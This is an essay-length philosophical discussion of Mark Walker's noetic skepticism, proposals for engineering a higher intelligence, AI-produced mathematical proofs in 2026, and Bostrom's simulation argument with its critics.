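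Other philosophers have doubted similar attempts to use science to support or refute skepticism. *How not to Argue from Science to Skepticism* (Maitzen 2014) criticizes five attempts to draw skeptical conclusions from science, and *When Science Confronts Philosophy* (Dietrich 2020) argues that a recent attempt to refute skepticism by experiment fails. Walker's local version is more modest than most because it requires only that one creature be able to think what another can't, and few would doubt that humans can think things spiders can't.

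Some evidence doesn't require a laboratory. Jiménez-Rolland's other example is the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who points out that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of the theories that later replaced their own. Stanford infers that we have too little reason to believe even some of our most successful theories. But the people who eventually thought of the replacements had the same kind of brain as those who hadn't. So the historical record is evidence that human imagination is slow, but Walker needs evidence that it has a fixed limit.

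### Three ways to build a higher intelligence

The *genetic* route gets the most space in the *Prolegomena*. Walker cites work on frog embryos in which RNA from a single gene, X-Otx2, produced a larger midbrain and forebrain. For humans, he proposes finding the genes that made our brains grow differently from those of chimpanzees and altering them in a fertilized egg. He admits that this outline leaves out a "myriad of details". A bigger brain might need a stronger heart, a different skeleton and a longer childhood. One of his own examples suggests that the results may be hard to control. Researchers who gave dwarf mice a rat gene for growth hormone ended up with mice one and a half times the normal size.

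He makes three inconsistent forecasts for this route. He says that, ethics aside, the engineering is "technically feasible today", that people will probably have the expertise in 5 to 25 years, and that, as a conservative estimate, they will have it sometime in the twenty-first century. Counted from March 2002, the second forecast covers 2007 to 2027.

Half of the prediction has come true, with a few months left. Biologists can edit the genes of human embryos, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. But biologists don't know which edits would produce a much larger brain that works. In 2020 biologists in Germany and Japan gave marmosets a gene found only in humans, and the fetuses developed a larger and more folded neocortex. In 2025 a team at Duke University inserted a human stretch of regulatory DNA into mice, whose brains grew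 about 6.5% larger. *Homo bigheadus* needs an increase of 69%, and Walker also needs the larger brain to make its owner more intelligent.

The *computer* route relies on an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The edge- and motion-detecting circuitry in the human retina handles about a million patches of the image ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each, so a computer would have to run a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, to match it. The circuitry weighs 0.02 grams. As the Foresight Institute quotes him, Moravec then multiplies by 75,000, because the whole brain weighs 1,500 grams, and gets 75 million MIPS, which he rounds up to 100 million. (Walker first gives the weight as 0.2 grams, but the sum works only with 0.02.)

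The rounding hardly matters because the method is so rough. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec 1998) compares volumes, takes the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, and arrives at the same total. Two assumptions are more serious. The method assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram as the retina, and that a program could do the brain's work as efficiently as programs detect edges.

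Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have enough power to match the brain in the 2020s, although Walker cites him for robots of that power going on sale around 2040. Moravec's estimate of the power needed is a hundred million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. A top consumer graphics card from 2025, priced at about $2,000, performs roughly 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second. These aren't quite the same unit, but they are close enough for an estimate this loose. To think like a person, the computer would also need the right program, and Moravec's estimate doesn't cover how to write one. A SIB would have to do far more than match humans.

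*Selective breeding* is by far the slowest method. Walker reports estimates, based on animals such as rats and dogs, that a statistically significant difference in intelligence would take three to ten generations. (The study in his footnote is about how quickly salmon populations stop interbreeding.) At his rate of three human generations per century, that would take 100 to 330 years, and a statistically significant difference can still be tiny. Walker remarks that 75 generations could have passed by now if people had adopted the breeding program in Plato's *Republic*.

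### What the result would mean

If the project fails, and the big-brained primate dies young or turns out no cleverer than we are, inflationism might be finished, but noetic skepticism would survive. The engineers might have chosen the wrong genes or neglected the blood supply. Or there might be a limit to intelligence that humans have nearly reached, leaving a great many truths that no creature will ever understand. The failure is therefore compatible both with humans being able to understand everything and with no creature being able to.

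If the project succeeds, humans might still be able to follow whatever the new creature discovers, given enough time and teaching. David Deutsch, who thinks that humans are already universal explainers, would expect this. Each discovery that people managed to learn would slightly support his view but could never prove it, because the next one might be beyond us. A primate made by adjusting the human genome could also share our blind spots, in which case its agreement with us would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

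Noetic skepticism, in the strong form that the experiment is meant to establish, is the claim that at least one truth is beyond human thought. One clear example would therefore prove it, but failures to find one, however many, would not refute it.

But humans might not recognize a clear example, because a profound theory and elaborate nonsense may look alike to people who can follow neither. Walker sees a version of this difficulty when he remarks that only creatures who transcended our understanding could say in detail what it lacks. Humans would have to judge by outward signs. If the creature kept making accurate predictions that nobody else could make, or built machines that worked for reasons no engineer could find, people would have good grounds for thinking that it knew something they didn't, but much weaker grounds for thinking that they *couldn't* know it. To support that stronger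 conclusion, the creature would have to try seriously to teach them and fail, and they would have to rule out that it was merely a bad teacher.

Animal experiments avoid this problem because humans are the higher intelligence. Walker suggests engineering a rat with a brain twice the normal size. If it could learn things that no ordinary rat can, the experimenters could tell, since they would understand both the task and the other rats' failure. He finds it difficult to see why humans should be exempt from what holds for every other animal. Deutsch disagrees, since in his view a universal mind differs in kind from a rat's. Such rats would show that what a mind can understand can depend on its brain, but not whether the human mind has already passed the last threshold.

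### The evidence from AI in 2026

Since a SIB can be a computer, AI systems might replace *Homo bigheadus* in Walker's experiment. In mathematics, they have gone beyond what experts had managed. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet.

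Some have overturned what experts believed. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^ω steps, where ω is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. Many computer scientists were extremely confident that ω is 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes how OpenAI's models proved that it is exactly 9/4, with an upper bound in October and the matching lower bound in late November.

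Mathematics also has a better outward sign than predictions or gadgets. In the programming language Lean, every step of a proof is explicit enough for a computer to check. Someone who trusts the checker and understands the statement of a theorem can know it is true without following the proof. The extreme case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's models to prove a generalized version of it in November. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

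People who have worked on such proofs have sometimes been able to understand them, even though this may look like the beginning of noetic skepticism come true. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted two standard assumptions, one about how hard it is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other about how hard it is to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof. The two computer scientists removed needless inventions and algebraic language from it, replaced a randomized algorithm with a deterministic one, and extended the result to a potentially harder problem. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed in the same month.

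Humans had also come close to finding this proof. By 2023, Vassilevska Williams and her student Shyan Akmal had tried the same approach on a few mathematical objects for which it didn't work, then put their notes away. After the proof appeared, she gave those notes and two older papers to two publicly available models. Each refuted a key related conjecture in under half an hour, and two further prompts led to the full result. Without the notes, both models failed on all three tries. The model that first found the proof had succeeded where people hadn't, but it used an idea they had already had.

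With the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, people had the right answer but no proof. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed it in 2009. It implies that quantum computers have no enormous advantage in how often they must consult the data to answer yes-or-no questions about most inputs. An attempted human proof that Aaronson blogged about in 2019 turned out to be wrong. An AI system proved the conjecture in November 2026, and Aaronson (2026) notes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the result is what he had predicted. Experts can sometimes follow a machine's proof almost at once. When a chatbot settled an 80-year-old geometry conjecture, the experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called its method "clever" and "elegant", which suggests they could follow it.

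It is doubtful that even the Unique Games proof is beyond human understanding. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, told Aaronson that it used a bizarre new recursive code, and called it "alien craziness". But many of her complaints were about the writing. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, and she had to ask an AI model to assemble basic claims scattered throughout the text. She also suspected there might be a proof using a more natural code. By 5 November, the leading headline in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, was "Mathematicians race to simplify AI proofs".

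None of these results is a truth that humans cannot conceive, and none could have been, because people posed the problems and so understood what an answer would mean before any machine found one. Anyone who understands the question about ω, for example, can understand the answer 9/4. The models also learned largely from human writing and may have picked up our concepts along with our theorems. The 3SUM proof relied on an approach that people had already tried, which is not what one would expect of a SIB, though later systems could still do better.

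The proofs could still test a slightly weaker possibility, that we are like the child who knows all the rules of chess but can never see why the player resigned. Mathematicians now have hundreds of new results to work through, many with machine-checked proofs, and AI models to help explain them. If they understand nearly all of these results within a decade or so, that will be some evidence for Deutsch's view. If nobody can follow some of the theorems, even with the best available explanations and after many attempts to simplify the proofs, that will be evidence that humans can state some truths they can't understand. The first alternative explanation to rule out would be that the proofs are simply too long.

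Philosophy has no such test at present. Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from its premises, but philosophers mostly disagree about the premises, as Chalmers pointed out. If a machine produced a complete theory of reality, a checker might confirm that the theory was consistent, but humans would still have to decide whether to believe its axioms.

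## How Walker's argument differs from the simulation argument

Walker is interested in what more intelligent beings might understand. The simulation argument is about what they might do with their computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, argues that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level survive to reach a "posthuman" stage, at which they would have most of the technology that physics allows.
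2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor simulations, which are computer simulations of people like their own forebears, detailed enough for those people to be conscious.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

He adds that if the third proposition is true, we should be almost certain that we are simulated. He doesn't claim that it is true, and suggests dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three.

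Bostrom wrote the first version of his simulation argument in 2001, and his argument and Walker's come from the same small circle. Bostrom thanks Walker for comments on the paper. The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early draft of it in *How to Live in a Simulation*, which came out in 2001 in the journal that published the *Prolegomena* a year later.

### From a fraction to a probability

Let f_P be the fraction of civilizations that reach the posthuman stage, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in ancestor simulations, and N_I the average number of simulations that each interested civilization runs. For every real history there are then, on average, f_P × f_I × N_I simulated ones. If each history contains about the same number of people, that number cancels out, and the fraction of people who are simulated is

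f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Suppose that 1% of civilizations reach the posthuman stage, that 1% of those run simulations, and that each of these runs a million. There are then 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 simulated histories for every real one, and f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. To bring it down to 1% without changing the million, f_P × f_I would have to be about one in a hundred million. (The formula can go wrong if civilizations that never run simulations are far more populous than those that do. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a patch for this in 2011.)

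A million may be a low guess. Bostrom puts the computing power of a human brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The lower figure comes from Moravec's retina method, which Walker also uses. For 100 billion people living 50 years each, Bostrom gets 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, though his numbers multiply out to about ten times that. He cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Even with the multiplication corrected, such a computer could run more than 60,000 complete human histories every second. Bostrom thinks simulating the surroundings would add little computation, because the simulators could leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looked.

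The simulation argument needs two further assumptions to move from claims about computers to claims about us. One is that a computer running the right program would be conscious. The other, which Bostrom calls a bland indifference principle, is that if you know that a fraction *x* of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you have no information about which group you belong to, your confidence that you are simulated should be *x*. He compares this to junk DNA. If 60% of people carry a DNA sequence with no noticeable effects, and you haven't had your DNA tested, you should be 60% confident that you carry it.

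### Makers and superiors

Both arguments use predictions about technology as grounds for doubt, but Bostrom's advanced beings matter because they may have made our world, while Walker's matter because they may understand things we can't. Either argument could be right without the other. The simulators might be no smarter than we are and just have better computers. Or our universe might not be a simulation and still have a final theory that is too hard for us to understand.

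The hypothesis that we are simulated is also easy to understand, but it is hard to find evidence against. In Walker's terms, it therefore belongs with justificatory skepticism, the doubt about evidence, rather than noetic skepticism, the doubt about what we can think. It differs from Descartes' demon because Bostrom offers a reason to think it might be *probable*.

Walker's picture of superior minds affects the second of Bostrom's propositions. If posthumans exceed us by as much as we exceed apes, it is hard to guess what they would want to do with their computers. Bostrom suggests that ancestor simulations might have negligible scientific value for them, given their "unfathomable intellectual superiority". People do study chimpanzees, so posthumans might still want to study us. Still, anyone who takes Walker seriously should find it harder to dismiss the possibility that posthumans aren't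 interested in running such simulations, and so has slightly less reason to believe that we are simulated.

Like Walker, Bostrom thinks that building something could provide evidence. He says that if humans ever run ancestor simulations, this will be strong evidence against his first two propositions, and we will have to conclude that we are simulated too.

### Does our physics apply to them?

In 1999 Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term prospects of technology, published a study of "Jupiter brains", hypothetical minds the size of a planet. He assumed that the laws of physics constrain all intelligent beings, whatever their culture or technology. The speed of light, for example, would limit how fast such a brain could think, since light takes nearly half a second to cross Jupiter.

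Walker accepts that physical laws bind everyone, but points out that Sandberg's argument also requires our current understanding of those laws to be correct. Creatures with vastly larger brains might be as amused by our speed limit as we are by Lord Kelvin's claim that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. The comparison is a bit unfair to physicists, because Kelvin was predicting what engineers could build, and birds had already shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, whereas the speed of light is among the best-tested limits in science. Walker has shown that physicists could be mistaken about this limit, but that gives us little reason to think they are.

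Bostrom also cites Sandberg's study, in a footnote on the theoretical limits of computation, but he doesn't rely on those limits. He allows that unknown physics might let posthumans exceed them, and bases his argument on a *lower* bound, using only mechanisms that scientists already understand. If Walker is right and higher minds are less constrained than we think, they could run even more simulations. The objection would weaken Bostrom's estimates only if less computation were possible than our physics implies, for instance if some undiscovered obstacle prevented anyone from building planet-sized computers.

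Physicists have also tried to test the simulation hypothesis directly. In 2012 Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage considered a universe that runs on a cubic grid, like the grids on which physicists simulate quarks. Such a grid would cap the energy of cosmic rays, and the most energetic ones might favor certain directions. From the cutoff that astronomers observe, the three physicists calculated that the spacing of any such grid must be below about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ meters, around a trillionth of the width of a proton. This doesn't rule out finer grids or simulations that use some other method. And if astronomers did find a grid, it might just mean that space is naturally grainy.

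In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculated the energy needed to simulate the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, or the coarsest version of the Earth consistent with observations of high-energy neutrinos. He found that even the coarse Earth would take an enormous amount of power. He concluded that no universe with our physics could be simulating ours, though he accepts that one with very different physics might. But Bostrom's simulators would compute much less than Vazza assumes. They would fake the neutrino readings, and if anybody noticed a mistake, they could edit that person's brain or rewind the simulation a few seconds.

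Birch (2012) shows in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism* that Bostrom can't rely too heavily on that last possibility. Bostrom has to trust our evidence about the physical limits of computation to show that posthumans could run huge numbers of simulations. But to apply the indifference principle, he has to assume that we have no evidence about whether we are simulated, and so no good evidence that we have two physical hands. Surely we know at least as much about our hands as about planet-sized computers.

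One possible response is that either we are simulated, or our physics is sound and one of the three propositions is true. Birch finds this interesting but denies that it settles how confident we should be that we are simulated. He changes the DNA example to explain why. Suppose someone tells you that 60% of people carry the sequence, but only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. You can't trust the figure if you may well be a carrier, and if you have reason to think you aren't one, you already have better evidence than the figure.

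Simulated scientists might be able to use the computers they see to infer a minimum power for the computer running their simulation, since a real computer must be at least as powerful as any virtual computer it runs. Birch replies that the simulators wouldn't have to run any powerful virtual machines. They could just give one observer the experience of seeing such machines, and she could infer only that at least one civilization was able to run at least one simulation.

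Birch's objection is more damaging than Walker's would be. Walker worries that limited minds have misunderstood the physics of their own universe, and Bostrom's lower bound mostly answers that worry. Birch worries that simulated minds may be studying the wrong universe, in which case our lower bound needn't hold in the one that contains the computer. Still, if someone is sure that she isn't simulated, trusts her physics and expects posthumans to run many simulations, she has to believe that nearly everybody with experiences like hers is simulated and that she is a rare exception. Whether she can reasonably believe this depends on the indifference principle.

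### Sims and sumans

Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, attacks the principle by inventing the word "suman". In his example, Rat is a perfectly rational person who stubbed her toe last night while watching baseball, drinking vodka and thinking about Bostrom's argument in her rocking chair. She is nearly certain that nobody else has ever done quite that. A "Sim" is a conscious simulated person, and a "suman" is either a human who has had an evening like Rat's or a Sim who hasn't.

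Suppose that 90% of people are Sims. Since hardly anybody has had an evening like Rat's, about 90% of people are sumans as well. Rat doesn't know whether she is a Sim or whether she is a suman, so the principle seems to imply that she should be 90% confident of each. But she did have that evening, so if she is a Sim she can't be a suman, and the two can't both be 90% likely.

According to Birch, Bostrom agrees with Weatherson that the principle is reasonable only as a starting point, before a person takes their own evidence into account. This removes the puzzle's contradiction if evenings like Rat's are equally rare among Sims and humans. Such evenings are then 81 times as common among non-sumans as among sumans. When Rat takes her evening into account, her confidence that she is a suman falls from 90% to 10%, while her confidence that she is a Sim stays at 90%.

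Much therefore depends on whether our evidence is equally likely for Sims and humans, and Weatherson sees no good reason to believe that it is. Lacking a reason to think that it is likelier for humans doesn't give us a reason to think that it isn't. Our evidence may also include more than our experiences. If it includes facts about what is happening to our eyes, no Sim could have it, because Sims have only simulated eyes. Weatherson concludes that Rat may rationally remain confident that she is human, even if she knows that most people are Sims.

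In *The simulation argument*, Bostrom (2005) addresses these points about evidence and artificial words. He also distinguishes his argument from traditional ones about brains in vats, since he begins by trusting the science that a traditional skeptic begins by doubting. The point about eyes is less reassuring than it might seem, because a Sim would be just as sure of having them. Weatherson's other point is harder to answer. Bostrom needs a positive reason to treat our experiences as neutral, and the DNA example doesn't supply one, because it stipulates that the sequence has no noticeable effects.

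### Would we be wrong about anything?

Chalmers argues in his book *Reality+* (2022) that if we are in a simulation, the things around us are real. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, quotes Chalmers's slogan that "virtual reality is genuine reality", though Godfrey-Smith doesn't take seriously the possibility that we live in a simulation. On Chalmers's view, if we learned that we are simulated, we would learn something surprising about what tables are made of, but there would still be tables. He holds that we can't know that we aren't simulated, but that most of our ordinary beliefs would be true either way.

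This works best for a complete simulation. Bostrom also considers "me-simulations", in which one person is conscious and everybody else only appears to be, and simulators who insert false memories. People in these simulations would be badly wrong about their friends or their past. Bostrom doesn't think we should worry much about me-simulations, because there would have to be about 100 billion times as many of them as ancestor simulations before most simulated people lived in one.

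In his paper on the four kinds of skepticism, Walker treats a computer-generated world as another defeater, like Dawn's identical twin. If Barry is a brain in a vat, the woman he thinks he saw at the bar was only a computer-generated image. Hilary Putnam's well-known answer to this kind of doubt relies on a causal theory of meaning, on which words refer to the things that cause us to use them. If I have always been a brain in a vat, my word "vat" refers to something in the computer's imagery, not to the real vat. I am not inside that kind of vat, so my statement "I am a brain in a vat" is false.

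Many people find this an odd sort of reassurance, and Walker has a good explanation of why. If, as Putnam holds, I can think only about things I have causal contact with, there must be many thoughts I can't have, including a detailed account of how I am being deceived. Putnam's theory therefore counters justificatory skepticism but provides a new argument for noetic skepticism. Nagel had made much the same point in *The View from Nowhere*.

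If the causal theory is correct, simulators could deprive us of the concepts that describe the real world just by making sure we never came into contact with anything of theirs. They wouldn't need to tamper with our reason, as Walker's demon does.

Lim, in *Why we are not living in the computer simulation*, applies the debate about Putnam to Bostrom, and argues that we neither are nor might be in any of the simulations Bostrom describes. But "computer" may differ from "vat", because it plausibly means anything that does a certain job, whatever it is made of. If so, simulated people could use the word for the machine that runs their world and understand their situation in outline. They might still have no concepts for the physics of the universe outside. On Chalmers's view, too, all our beliefs about tables could be true even if we had no idea what kind of universe contains the computer.

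### Is it a live possibility?

Nobody believes that they are a brain in a vat, so the possibility might seem easy to ignore. Frances (2005), in *When a Skeptical Hypothesis Is Live*, looks at hypotheses that experts do believe. Suppose Jo thinks a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, then learns that many leading scientists blame supervolcanoes and that she can't refute them. Even if she is right, it seems she no longer knows it. Frances applies the same reasoning to philosophers who are aware of respectable theories on which, for example, no physical object is colored. If the argument works, these philosophers don't know that fire engines are red, although people who have never heard of the theories do.

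The simulation hypothesis falls somewhere between the vat and the volcanoes. Bostrom gives it about one chance in three. In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2014) defends being about 99% confident that the world is broadly as it seems and leaving about 1% for radically skeptical possibilities, including simulation. But Frances counts a hypothesis as live only if experts have several independent sources of evidence for it. The simulation hypothesis doesn't currently qualify, since nearly all of the case for it is Bostrom's argument.

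Walker's inconceivable theories can't be live either, because experts can't evaluate a theory that nobody can state. The general claim that some truths are beyond us has respectable supporters, such as Nagel and McGinn. But it doesn't conflict with any particular belief of ours, so it wouldn't stop Jo from knowing about the meteorite.

### Walker's later skepticism

Walker (2015) goes further in *Underdetermination Skepticism and Skeptical Dogmatism* than he did in 2002. He argues against the Mundane World Hypothesis, that we have material bodies, live in a material world, and perceive things because ordinary material objects affect our senses. A traditional skeptic says that some rival hypothesis, such as that we are in the Matrix, has just as much support, so we should suspend judgment. Walker observes that there are many such rivals. If they are all equally well supported, the mundane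 hypothesis is probably *false*. He calls this view skeptical-dogmatism.

If the mundane hypothesis has one equally well-supported rival, its probability is 50%, and suspending judgment seems right. But it could have three rivals: we are in the Matrix, a demon is deceiving us, or the world consists only of minds and their ideas. If these three and the mundane hypothesis have equal support and exhaust the possibilities, each has a probability of 25%, so the mundane hypothesis is 75% likely to be false.

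A common reply is that the mundane hypothesis is simpler than its rivals and so deserves more confidence. Walker (2016), in *Occam’s Razor, Dogmatism, Skepticism, and Skeptical Dogmatism*, argues that this may be enough to answer the skeptic but not the skeptical-dogmatist. Suppose simplicity raises the probability of the mundane hypothesis to 40% and leaves 20% for each of its three rivals. The mundane hypothesis is then twice as likely as any one of them, but still more likely false than true. The skeptic also has to appeal to simplicity, to raise the mundane hypothesis to 50% and justify suspending judgment.

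Walker's argument is weakest in how it counts hypotheses. A critic could divide the mundane hypothesis into ten versions with different laws of physics and give each the same share of probability as the Matrix. Walker can answer that he is only borrowing the skeptic's premise that the rivals are equally good, but then the result may be a reason to reject that premise. Bostrom's argument is stronger here. His principle of indifference applies to which *person* we are, not to which hypothesis is true, and he says that this spares him the usual paradoxes. There is a fact about how many people are simulated, even if nobody knows it, whereas the number of hypotheses depends on how one divides them up.

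In his most recent work, Walker takes a position close to Chalmers's. G. E. Moore held up his hands and claimed to prove that there is an external world. His premises were that here are two hands, and that if there are hands, there is an external world. Ranalli and Walker (2025), in *Metaphysical ecumenicalism and Moore's proof*, accept that there are hands but deny that an external world follows. They think a hand can be material, virtual or even immaterial, just as a table can be made of wood or plastic. Moore's first premise is plausible if "hands" covers all of these, but his second is true only if the word means material hands.

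Ranalli and Walker imagine God revealing that the world is immaterial. A company's lawyers then argue that an employee who lost his hands in its machinery never had any. Ranalli and Walker think nobody would accept this, because we would say that hands had turned out to be immaterial. They also informally surveyed people about how many hands Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, has while he is plugged in. His body is lying in a pod, and he has never seen or used its hands. Of several hundred non-philosophers, very few said he has only the two in the pod. The rest were split about equally between those who counted only the two he uses in the Matrix and those who counted all four. Among fewer than 20 philosophers, the three answers were about equally popular. Ranalli and Walker say linguists or psychologists should test the idea properly.

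If they are right, one can believe that the mundane hypothesis is probably false and still be confident of having hands, since the hypothesis also requires those hands to be material. Skeptical-dogmatism then threatens far fewer ordinary beliefs than it first appears to. Barry, too, might be right that Dawn is at a bar even in a computer-generated world, if bars can be virtual and she is in that world with him.
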